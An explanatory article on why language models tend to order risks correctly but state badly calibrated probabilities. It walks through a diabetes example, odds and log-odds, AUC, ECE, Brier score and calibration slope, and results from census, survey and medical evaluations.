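# Why language models rank risks well but state their probabilities badly

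## Ordering risks and stating probabilities are different abilities

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask chatbots, which run on these models, many questions about risk, such as whether a symptom points to a disease, whether a job applicant will do well, or whether a cyberattack will succeed. The answers can be good in two ways, by giving higher probabilities to cases where the outcome is more likely and by giving probabilities that match how often the outcome happens. Language models usually rank cases roughly correctly, but the probabilities they state are often far off.

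*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a user with persistent fatigue wonders how likely she is to have diabetes. She is 45, does not smoke and has a body mass index of 29, which is in the overweight range (25 to 29.9).

To answer, it helps to know the direction of each factor's effect: diabetes risk rises with age and weight, and in the United States it is lower for women than for men. These facts are common knowledge and are often repeated in health writing. An answer also requires the size of each effect, because "higher" could mean a tenth higher or five times higher, and the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that has diabetes. Someone who knows only the directions can rank this woman's risk against her neighbors' fairly well but can't tell whether her probability is 3% or 40%.

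### What the recorded rates look like

*Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports US rates from a national survey that combined interviews with blood tests between August 2021 and August 2023. The base rate among adults aged 20 and over was 15.8%. The rate was 13.7% among women and 18.0% among men. It was 3.6% at ages 20 to 39 and 17.7% at ages 40 to 59. It was 6.8% among adults of normal weight or below, 12.3% among overweight adults and 24.2% among adults with obesity. The report has no breakdown by smoking.

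Even the direction of an effect depends on the comparison. A person with a body mass index of 29 has a higher risk than a slim person, but overweight people as a group have a lower risk than the national average, because adults with obesity raise that average.

The rate also depends on what "has diabetes" means. The 17.7% for ages 40 to 59 combines 12.1% who had a diagnosis with 5.6% whose blood tests showed undiagnosed diabetes. The woman in the example is unsure whether she has diabetes, so she presumably has no diagnosis. Among people her age without one, the rate is 5.6 out of the remaining 87.9, or about 6%. So 18%, 12% and 6% are all correct for this age group, each for a slightly different question. The rest of the example uses total diabetes, diagnosed and undiagnosed.

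### Odds, odds ratios and log-odds

Risk models usually work with odds rather than directly with percentages. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a base rate of 15.8% gives odds of 0.158/0.842, or about 0.19. The difference between odds and probability is small for rare outcomes and larger for common ones. *Odds Ratios*, a JAMA statistics guide, gives the examples of a probability of 0.05, which corresponds to odds of 0.052, and a probability of 0.3, which corresponds to odds of 0.43.

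An odds ratio, a common way to report effect size, compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds of diabetes are 0.140 for overweight adults and 0.073 for adults of normal weight or below, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. It is easy to misread this as "1.9 times as likely", which is close enough here but inaccurate when the outcome is more common. In the data on 11-year-olds that Bland and Altman (2000) analyze in *The odds ratio*, 25.1% of children with eczema had hay fever, against 6.4% of the others. The odds ratio is 4.89, while the ratio of the two percentages is 3.91.

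An odds ratio gives a probability only when combined with a starting probability. An odds ratio of 1.9 raises a probability of 6.8% to 12.3%, and a probability of 50% to about 66%.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and anything rarer is negative. The attraction of this scale is that multiplying odds turns into adding log-odds, so a model can start from the base rate and add or subtract something for each factor. The woman's case makes a rough worked example:

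| Step | Change in log-odds | Running total | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | | −1.67 | 15.8% |
| Female | −0.17 | −1.84 | 13.7% |
| Aged 40 to 59 | +0.14 | −1.70 | 15.4% |
| Overweight | −0.29 | −1.99 | 12.0% |

Each change is the difference between that group's log-odds and the national figure. Adding the changes to the national log-odds gives a probability of about 12%. This estimate is rough because it treats age, sex and weight as unrelated when they are related. Her age of 45 is also near the bottom of its band, and her body mass index of 29 is near the top of its band. Still, the calculation puts her risk somewhere around the low teens, so an answer of 40% would require an error in the national figure or in the changes.

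### Right order, wrong numbers

Ordering, which statisticians call discrimination, is how well a set of estimates ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. Calibration is how closely the estimated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases to which it assigns a 20% probability will have the outcome. Two invented sets of estimates, shown next to the recorded rates by age, illustrate that estimates can have one of these properties and completely lack the other.

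| Age group | Recorded rate | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 39 | 3.6% | 15% | 15.8% |
| 40 to 59 | 17.7% | 45% | 15.8% |
| 60 and over | 27.3% | 60% | 15.8% |

Estimator A ranks the age groups perfectly but more than doubles every risk. Estimator B gives every adult the base rate of 15.8%. It is perfectly calibrated, since 15.8% of those adults have diabetes, but it is useless for deciding whom to test first. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) state formally in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is calibrated by definition.

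Halving or squaring all of A's numbers would not change its ranking. Any measure that depends only on order, including the widely used AUC, therefore cannot detect the error.

### How a language model comes to give a number

Estimator A could be an ordinary statistical model with a bad starting point. With a language model, it is less obvious why there should be a probability estimate at all, or which number to use as that estimate.

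*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) examines this problem across the stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The model learns to assign probabilities to what an author would write next. Developers then train it on examples of requests with helpful responses, and usually go on to reward responses that people prefer or that pass some check. All of this later training, called instruction tuning here, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Neither stage ordinarily compares the model's numbers with a count of sick and healthy people, and anything the model has learned about diabetes rates came from text.

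One way to get a probability out of the finished model is to look at token probabilities, the weights the model assigns to possible next tokens. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.01 and "B" a probability of 0.03, the estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. The remaining 0.96 belongs to other tokens and is ignored. Because a model may favor whichever option comes first, researchers usually repeat the question with the options swapped and average the results. If a company does not expose token probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

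The other method is to ask the model for the probability and read the number it writes. This stated probability is what nearly every user sees. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) rightly lists it as "a separate observable channel", because a written "12%" is text like any other and may differ from the probability the same model would put on "yes".

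Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show why the routes can disagree even when a model has learned the true probability. If the prompt is the start of a story about a coin toss, the weight on "heads" reflects how often writers choose that word, which has little to do with this coin. If the prompt asks for a prediction, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, so an ideal predictor puts all its weight on "heads". The right answer is 60% only if the prompt asks for the probability. They conclude that, unless one trains a separate probability estimator, the sound method is to have the model state the probability. Their argument is about which question to ask, and the probability the model states can still be inaccurate.

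### A probability about the world, or confidence in an answer

Much of the research on whether language models "know what they know" concerns another kind of number, the model's confidence in its own answer. If a model says it is 70% sure that London is the capital of England, the 70% describes the state of the model's knowledge rather than how often something happens.

The 12% for the woman with fatigue is a claim about the world, that about 12 in 100 people who fit her description have diabetes. The model's confidence in that figure would be a separate probability. The problem with models' risk estimates is with probabilities about the world, but the word "calibration" is used for both kinds. A model whose "70% sure" answers are right 70% of the time is calibrated about its own answers, but its estimate of how common diabetes is may still be far off.

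Because of this difference, a quiz can hide overconfidence that the diabetes question exposes. On a quiz question with one right answer, more knowledge should always push confidence toward 100%, so a well-informed model that habitually drifts toward 0 or 100% will look fine. On the diabetes question, more knowledge about the population should bring the estimate closer to the true share, and even a perfect forecaster with the same four facts has to give a middling number. Cruz and colleagues call such tasks "unrealizable", meaning that the facts in the question do not settle the outcome.

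The uncertainty comes from what the description leaves out. The woman either has diabetes or does not, and a blood test would largely settle which. If the prompt included the result, the question would be much more like a quiz question.

Measuring accuracy will not expose the problem either. A model that answers "no diabetes" for every overweight adult in the United States is correct about 88% of the time, even though it doesn't distinguish between people or estimate their risk.

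### Who depends on the number itself

For some purposes, a ranking is enough. A clinic with ten appointments and fifty patients needs to know who should come first. But many medical rules compare a probability with a cut-off, so the probability's actual value matters. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes how doctors use cut-offs in suspected appendicitis to decide on a scan or an operation.

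Conventional risk scores can order patients about equally well and still lead to very different treatment decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million patients. The models ordered patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but Framingham overestimated the risks. If treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore nearly double the number of men selected for treatment.

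Risk analysts also often cannot check their estimates against outcomes. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses language models in place of the expert panels that estimate, for example, the chance that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital will succeed. One successful attack is compatible with a true rate of 20% or of 80%. Errors also compound when such estimates are used in larger calculations. If an attack needs three steps and each has a 40% chance of success given the one before, the attack has about a 6% chance of succeeding. If each step has a 60% chance, the attack's chance rises to about 22%.

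Researchers who use models to simulate surveys need the spread of answers within a group, since people of the same age, sex and income don't all give the same answer. Statisticians may want a starting estimate, or prior, for a situation where they have no data yet. *Depth or Description?* (2026) takes such priors from four language models and updates them as real counts arrive, warning that token probabilities "are not automatically probabilities". This use is fairly safe as long as real counts become available to correct the priors.

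Good ordering does harm when users have no counts to check a probability against, and most have none. Someone who doubts a model's 40% for the woman with fatigue will probably test it by changing the question. The number falls if she is 25 and slim, and rises if she is 65 with obesity. The explanation that comes with each figure includes the right factors and gets their directions right. All these checks test ordering, and Estimator A would pass them. To catch the error, the user would have to know the recorded rate, and someone who knew it would have had less reason to ask. Professional training is not much protection, since doctors often misread statistical risk too, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work.

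## How ordering and numerical accuracy are measured separately

A user with no recorded rates can test only the ordering. Researchers who have outcomes for many people can also test whether the probabilities are accurate, and they use different measures for accuracy and ordering. The invented example below has four groups of 100 people, and a model gives everyone in a group the same probability.

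| Group | True rate | People with the outcome | Model's probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 10% | 8 points |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 25% | 20 points |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 40% | 30 points |
| 4 | 20% | 20 | 70% | 50 points |

Of the 400 people, 37 (9.25%) have the outcome. The model ranks the groups correctly but overstates every group's risk by a factor of 3.5 to 5.

### Measuring the order

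AUC is the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. To compute it, pair everyone who has the outcome with everyone who doesn't, and count:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

There are 37 × 363 = 13,431 pairs here. The person with the outcome has the higher score in 8,080 of them and the lower score in 2,180. The remaining 3,171 are ties, because both people belong to the same group. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (8,080 + 1,585.5) / 13,431, or 0.72.

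The AUC is only 0.72, even though the groups are ordered perfectly, because 17 of the 37 people with the outcome are outside the highest-risk group and 80 of the 100 people inside it don't have the outcome. The true rates give the same 0.72, and nobody who knew only a person's group could do better. An AUC therefore depends on how informative the available facts are as well as on how well the model uses them, so two AUCs are comparable only if they come from the same people and the same facts.

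AUC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Higher scores stay higher and equal scores stay equal, so the numbers of correct, wrong and tied pairs don't change. For instance, squaring the model's probabilities turns them into 1%, 6.25%, 16% and 49%. The average error drops from 27 points to about 9, but the AUC is still 0.72.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of this. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

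If an estimator gives all 400 people in the example the average of 9.25%, every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5. The estimates are still perfectly calibrated, like Estimator B's 15.8% for every adult.

When a study has rates for groups rather than outcomes for individuals, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the groups by the model's estimates and again by the true rates, and take the difference d between each group's two ranks. For n groups without ties,

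ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The model in the example scores 1. Swapping either the top two groups or the bottom two would lower its score to 0.8. AUC would fall to 0.65 for the swap at the top but only to 0.70 for the swap at the bottom, where few people have the outcome. Spearman's correlation doesn't reflect how far apart the groups are or how many people a mistake affects. It is also easy to score well by luck when there are few groups. A random ordering of four groups has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect.

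A model can also score well on numerical accuracy while ordering groups poorly. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated answers about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust with real answers from up to 687 demographic groups. Its accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and a group's real answers. Its structure score is the Spearman correlation between how far apart each pair of groups is in the survey and how far apart the pair is in the model's answers. The study tested 164 combinations of model variant, question and way of asking, with models that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and open models of up to about 31 billion parameters. The median accuracy was about 0.83, which would look respectable on its own, but the median structure score was about 0.06. The structure score doesn't fully test order, because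 a model that reversed the answer scale, making the happiest groups the unhappiest, would keep all the distances and could still score 1.

### Measuring the size of the error

The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the estimates and the true rates. In the example it is (8 + 20 + 30 + 50) / 4 = 27 points. It does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low, and it counts an 8-point error the same on a 2% risk as on a 50% risk.

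The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the population. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) tested survey simulations with a model called Jev. On a question about similarity in the workplace, the model's estimate for the whole population was off by 1.9 percentage points. But among women who reported traditional values, the model's estimate was 19.7%, while the real share was 62.4%.

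Expected calibration error, or ECE, does not need a true rate for each group. Researchers sort people into bins by their scores and compare each bin's average score with the share of its members who had the outcome:

ECE = Σ (bin's share of all people) × |bin's average score − bin's outcome rate|

Cruz and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, a common choice. Each group in the example has its own bin, so the ECE is 0.27, the same 27 points as before. The two measures differ for the constant answer of 9.25%, because ECE groups people who received similar scores, while the mean absolute error groups people who fit the same description. All 400 people fall in one bin, where the average score equals the outcome rate, so the ECE is 0. The mean absolute error is 5.75 points because 9.25% is wrong for each of the four groups.

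Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives 2% to a group whose true rate is 8%, and 8% to an equally large group whose true rate is 2%. Both scores fall in the lowest of the ten bins, where the average score and the average rate are both 5%. The ECE is therefore zero, although the model ranks the groups in the wrong order and its AUC is 0.34. This cancellation is especially likely for rare outcomes, because most reasonable scores for them fall in the lowest bin. Bins that hold equal numbers of people separate the scores better.

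Using more bins only partly solves the problem. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that 15 bins understated the error for some combinations of model and data. But *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that in a limited sample the estimate can be too high as well as too low. If each of the 400 people in the example had a separate bin, even the true rates would have an ECE of about 0.16, because one person's outcome is always 0 or 1. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of people. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of people, so that eight times as many people would justify twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classification algorithm that learns the relation between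 scores and outcomes. Small differences in ECE between two models mean little unless the bins and samples match.

Mean absolute error and ECE can also understate serious errors about rare outcomes, because those errors can be small in percentage points. If a model states a 2% risk as 4%, its estimate is double the true risk, but the error is only 2 percentage points.

In *MedJev* (2026), a medical model of the same name gave hospital patients an average probability of death of 31.2%, but only 2.6% died. Its ECE was 0.286, the difference between those two figures. ECE equals that difference only when the errors in all the bins have the same sign, so the model overestimated risk in nearly every bin. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same model had an ECE of only 0.039.

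### The Brier score combines order and accuracy

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, coded 1 if it happened and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Someone in group 4 with the outcome contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and someone in that group without it contributes 0.49. Over all 400 people the average is 0.176.

For a group with true rate r, the average contribution is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². The first term is uncertainty that can't be removed without more facts about each person. It averages 0.079 in the example, which is the Brier score of the true rates. The second term is the penalty for inaccurate probabilities, and it averages 0.097 for the model. The constant answer of 9.25% has a penalty of only 0.005 and a Brier score of 0.084. The model's score is therefore about twice as bad as the constant answer's, even though the model ranks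 the groups perfectly and the constant answer doesn't rank them at all.

A model can still have a lower Brier score than a better-calibrated one. If a model overstated each of the four risks by half, giving 3%, 7.5%, 15% and 30%, it would score 0.083, slightly better than the perfectly calibrated constant forecast. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) warns of this and recommends evaluating the two properties separately.

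The Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is. Predicting the average rate for everyone scores 0.25 when half the people have the outcome, 0.09 when a tenth do and 0.01 when a hundredth do. A score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent for the most common of these outcomes but very poor for the rarest. To adjust for this, the scaled Brier score divides the Brier score by the score of that constant prediction and subtracts the result from 1. On this scale, the constant prediction scores 0 and the model scores −1.1. Even predicting each group's true rate scores only 0.06, because knowing someone's group leaves most of the uncertainty about their outcome.

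### The calibration intercept and slope

Neither the ECE nor the Brier score shows in which direction the numbers are wrong. For that, statisticians regress the recorded outcomes on the model's log-odds:

ln(P/(1−P)) = α + β × ln(p/(1−p))

Here p is the model's probability and P is the probability that best fits the outcomes. Perfect estimates give an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. Researchers commonly fit the equation twice, first with β fixed at 1 to get the intercept and then with β free to get the slope.

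In the example, the intercept is −2.03. A negative intercept means the model's risk estimates are too high overall, and since e to the power 2.03 is about 7.6, its odds are about 7.6 times too high. The slope is 0.79. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too spread out, and here the differences between groups in the model's log-odds should be about a fifth smaller. The intercept and slope help in looking for causes, because a wrong base rate shifts every estimate and mainly affects the intercept, while exaggerated effect sizes spread the estimates out and lower the slope.

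*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) found both faults in ClaMPAPP, which combines a language model with a conventional machine-learning model to assess possible appendicitis in children. Among patients in Regensburg, its ordering was excellent and its slope was 1.11, but the intercept was −2.94, so its risk estimates were far too high. Among patients in Düsseldorf, the intercept was −0.06 and the slope was 0.51, so the estimates were about right on average but much too extreme for individual patients.

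Van Calster and colleagues warned in 2019 that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee that risks are right across the whole range. A straight line can miss a curved pattern of errors, so statisticians also plot observed rates against predicted ones. The slope alone is even less informative, because multiplying all the predicted odds by ten leaves it unchanged. Stevens and Poppe reviewed 40 papers that used the slope in a 2018 abstract for the MEMTAB symposium and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

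For the four groups, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Model | 9.25% for everyone | True rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 27 points | 5.75 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.176 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Calibration intercept | −2.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.79 | undefined | 1 |

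### Where the true rates come from

For real-world questions, researchers usually take the true rates from a survey, and the choice of survey affects how accurate a model appears. Plečko and colleagues use several sources, including the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey of US adults run by the CDC, the US public health agency. The CDC's *BRFSS Overview* says that the survey excludes people in institutions, that the 2023 data lack Kentucky and Pennsylvania, and that all answers are self-reported. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes will presumably say they don't have it. At ages 40 to 59, a model that correctly stated the total rate of diagnosed and undiagnosed diabetes could therefore appear more than 5 percentage points too high.

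The prompt has to specify the same population as the data. Cruz and colleagues tell the model that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018, because one set of scores generally can't be calibrated to several populations at once. The sample question about marijuana in Plečko and colleagues gives only the person's age, with no country or year, though they score the answers against a 2023 US survey. A model that gave a good estimate for another country or decade would score worse, so part of the measured error may come from the question's wording.

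Researchers then divide the respondents into cells, such as women aged 40 to 59, and compute a weighted rate in each:

rate = Σ(w × y) / Σw

The weight w is the number of people in the population that a respondent represents. Surveys reach some kinds of people more easily than others, and the weights correct for this. The telephone survey's weights make the sample match each state's mix of ages, sexes, races, education levels and several other traits.

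Small cells give unreliable rates. Under the rules in CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, the agency's statisticians suppress any percentage in their own reports that is based on fewer than 30 people or on an effective sample size (the number of people adjusted for clustered sampling and unequal weights) below 30. They also check the width of the 95% confidence interval, the range that should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. If the interval is between 5 and 30 percentage points wide, it must be no wider than 1.3 times the rate.

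These rules make it hard to publish rates for rare outcomes. Suppose the four groups in the example were survey cells with an effective sample size of 100 each. The interval around the 2% rate would run from about 0.2% to 7%, and the interval around the 5% rate from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The agency would publish neither rate because both intervals are too wide, but the 10% rate would narrowly pass.

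Dividing people by several traits soon leaves groups too small to give reliable rates. For questions that combine two to five traits, Plečko and colleagues fit a statistical model to the survey and treat its predictions for respondents left out of the fitting as the true probabilities, so these are themselves estimates.

A bootstrap accounts for sampling error in the survey. It draws new samples of the same size from the respondents, with repeats allowed, and measures how far the rates move. A language model gets a full score if its estimates differ from the recorded rates by no more than this resampling commonly produces. Tests on individual outcomes need large samples too. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cited a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. If 2% of people have the outcome, that requires a sample of about 10,000.

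### The baseline decides the verdict

A mean error of 27 points is good or bad only in comparison with a baseline. Researchers have used at least five, and the model in the example beats only the weakest.

| Baseline | Baseline's mean error | Model's error compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing (50% for everyone) | 40.75 points | about a third smaller |
| Five real people sampled from each group | about 12.6 points | 2.1 times as large |
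| Always 0% | 9.25 points | 2.9 times as large |
| Population average (9.25% for everyone) | 5.75 points | 4.7 times as large |
| Regression fitted to ample data on the groups | close to 0 | far larger |

The comparison with a handful of real people comes from *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025). They draw five cases, combine them with a flat starting assumption that favors no particular rate, and divide the language model's error by the error of the resulting estimate. The ratio is easy to interpret because it shows whether the model's knowledge gives a better estimate than five observations do. The test is lenient for rare outcomes because five people without the outcome, combined with the flat assumption, give an estimate of one in seven, or 14%, even if the true rate is 2%.

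Plečko and colleagues turn distance into a score out of 100. Leaving aside the allowance for sampling error, the formula is

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / baseline's distance)

with negative results raised to zero. Against uniform guessing alone, the example's model would score 34. But for yes-or-no questions with several traits, they use whichever baseline is closer to the truth: uniform guessing, or a flat 0% or 100% according to which side of 50% the average falls. Always answering 0% misses by only 9.25 points in the example, so the model scores zero despite its perfect ordering. Giving everyone the population average scores 38, although its AUC is 0.5.

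Plečko and colleagues treat the flat 0% or 100% as "effectively no probabilistic knowledge", but this baseline is hard to beat for rare outcomes. When all the true rates are low, 0% is always close, and any model that more than doubles the risks will have larger errors. A model that scores zero on this scale states bad probabilities, but it may still distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

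They also calculate that the population average would score 46 on a subset of their tasks, and that using it as the baseline would bring the score of every model they tested close to zero. This baseline is fair for someone who could look up the average, but less fair as a test of a model's knowledge, because the baseline's average is calculated from the data, while the model has to come up with its own.

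A fitted regression instead estimates how much anyone could predict from the facts in the prompt. Cruz and colleagues train theirs on 1.5 million census records. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) uses a regression on the same six personal characteristics that its prompts contain. Researchers need to test the regression on people left out of the fitting, or the baseline will look too strong. On one of that paper's survey questions, agreement between predicted and real answers (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.31 to 0.37 for people left out of the fitting, and 0.39 when the same people were used for both fitting and testing. Even when tested properly, such a regression has an advantage over a language model because it was fitted to the outcomes of similar people.

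### Memorized tables and agreement with experts

A model may do well because the answer was in its training data. Plečko and colleagues got some of their best results on arrests, occupations and college degrees, topics with detailed statistics on government websites. They tested two older models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, for memorization by checking whether the models scored higher on questions where they were more certain of the answer. They found no such pattern. This is some evidence that the models hadn't memorized question-and-answer pairs, but a model could have learned from the published tables without ever seeing the questions.

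Renda and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing combinations of traits at random, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. Few people would have published that figure. For a user who wants a well-known rate, a memorized table is as good as any other source. But success on published tables is misleading when researchers take it as evidence about combinations that nobody has tabulated, like the age, weight and smoking status of the woman with fatigue.

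When outcomes haven't been recorded, as with the ransomware attacks that Lorenz and Fritz studied, researchers may compare the model's estimates with those of human experts. If a panel had given the same estimates as the model for the four groups (10%, 25%, 40% and 70%), the model's error against the panel would be zero. Such agreement is less surprising when the model has learned from texts that the experts wrote or read. It can show that the model is a cheap substitute for the panel, but it can't show that the panel is well calibrated. Researchers would have to compare the panel's estimates with actual outcomes to find that out.

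## What tests against survey and health data show

Researchers have checked language models' estimates against census records, health surveys, hospital data and newly published medical findings. The models usually rank people or groups better than they state probabilities, but in some tests the rankings are also poor, and in a few the probabilities are good. Many of the studies measure only one of the two abilities, so a model that did badly on one was often not tested on the other.

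### Predicting income from census records

Cruz and colleagues measured both how well models rank risks and how accurate their stated probabilities are. Their 2024 results are now dated, but the test was large and is easy to interpret. They took 160,000 employed people from the 2018 American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, and asked 17 models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Of these people, 37% did. The prompt gave ten facts about each person: age, sex, race, place of birth, education, marital status, position in the household, occupation, type of employer and weekly working hours.

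The models had between 2 billion and 141 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Most were open models, such as Meta's Llama 3, Mistral's models and Google's Gemma, and one was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Their prompts contained no solved examples. For comparison, the researchers used 1.5 million other records to fit two conventional models, logistic regression (a linear model) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

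In the main version of the test, the language models chose between "below $50,000" and "above $50,000", and the researchers took the estimate from the token probabilities. Fourteen of the 17 reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, so most of them ranked people by income better than the linear model, which had learned from 1.5 million answers and reached 0.79. XGBoost reached 0.90.

The numbers were much worse. ECE was between 0.14 and 0.32 for 15 of the 17 models, against 0.03 for the linear model. Here are some of the results:

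| Estimator | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a number | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Linear model | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 37% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |

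Eight of the 17 models had worse Brier scores than a constant prediction of 37%, the share of people who earned more than $50,000. In the most extreme case, Gemma 7B gave everyone a very high probability of earning more than that, so its yes-or-no predictions were right for only 37% of people. But the small differences between its probabilities still tracked income well enough to give an AUC of 0.84.

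Larger models generally ranked people better, but size did not reliably improve calibration. Giving the models more information also generally improved ranking but not calibration. Cruz and colleagues started with two facts about each person and added two more at a time. AUC rose with each addition for every model except the two versions of Gemma 2B, the smallest. ECE stayed about level for the Llama models and seemed to get worse for the Mistral models.

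The errors also differed between groups of people. The differences were largest in the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, which scored Black people an average of 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. These errors also harm the ranking, because they put one of two people with equal chances ahead of the other.

### One good result does not carry over

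GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when the researchers asked it for the probability instead of a choice between two answers. Its Brier score was then better than the linear model's. Anyone who had tested it only on income might have concluded that it was ready for use as a risk model. But Cruz and colleagues ran four more tests on the same survey, and there it did worse:

| Question | GPT-4o mini's ECE | GPT-4o mini's AUC | Linear model's AUC | XGBoost's AUC |
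|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns more than $50,000 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Has public health insurance | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Commutes for more than 20 minutes | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Changed address in the past year | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Has a job | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

On every task at least one language model was well calibrated, but it was a different model each time. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users will probably always need some data with known outcomes to check whether a model works for their question. This requirement removes much of the appeal of language models, which is that they need no such data.

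The models' ranking failed most clearly on the address question, which concerned people aged 18 to 35. Even with multiple-choice answers, the 17 models had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, where 0.50 is guessing. The task was hard, but XGBoost reached 0.74 with the same facts. Its large lead over the linear model suggests that the facts matter mainly in combination. If so, a single pattern, such as young people moving more often, would not help a model much.

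Some models' probabilities on this question were nevertheless well calibrated. When asked for a probability, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.52. Like Estimator B, which gave every adult the same risk, it was about right on average but nearly useless for ranking people.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) extended this kind of test to 31 datasets, again measuring both how well the models ranked risks and how accurate their probabilities were. It used GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so these results also describe older models. Calibration was poor, and the models often misjudged the overall scale of the risks even where their AUCs were high. On many tasks, the scores still helped to pick out the predictions most likely to be wrong, a use that doesn't depend on their scale. A user could then set those predictions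 aside.

### Rates and averages for whole groups

Other studies ask models about groups instead of individuals, for example what share of people of a certain age have used marijuana. Plečko and colleagues published the broadest test of this kind in November 2025. It has 169 tasks from ten US datasets covering subjects such as health, drug use, work, spending, politics and crime. In 75 tasks the prompt describes a group by one trait, and in the other 94 by two to five traits. The test measures only how accurate the models' estimates are, not how well they rank the groups.

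Open models, including Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4, answered all the tasks. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a baseline without knowledge, the best average was 41 for groups defined by one trait and 33 for groups defined by several. For these scores, the models picked a probability from 22 options (0%, 0–5%, 5–10% and so on up to 100%). When the researchers used the token probabilities of the answers instead, the best averages were 22 and 17.

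The drop from 41 to 33 may have causes other than the extra traits, because the tasks with several traits also have a tougher baseline and come from only four of the ten datasets. Within those tasks, scores did not clearly fall as the number of traits rose from two to five.

Plečko and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the tasks with several traits. Both beat the open models, but no model scored much higher than 46, the score for answering with the population average on those tasks.

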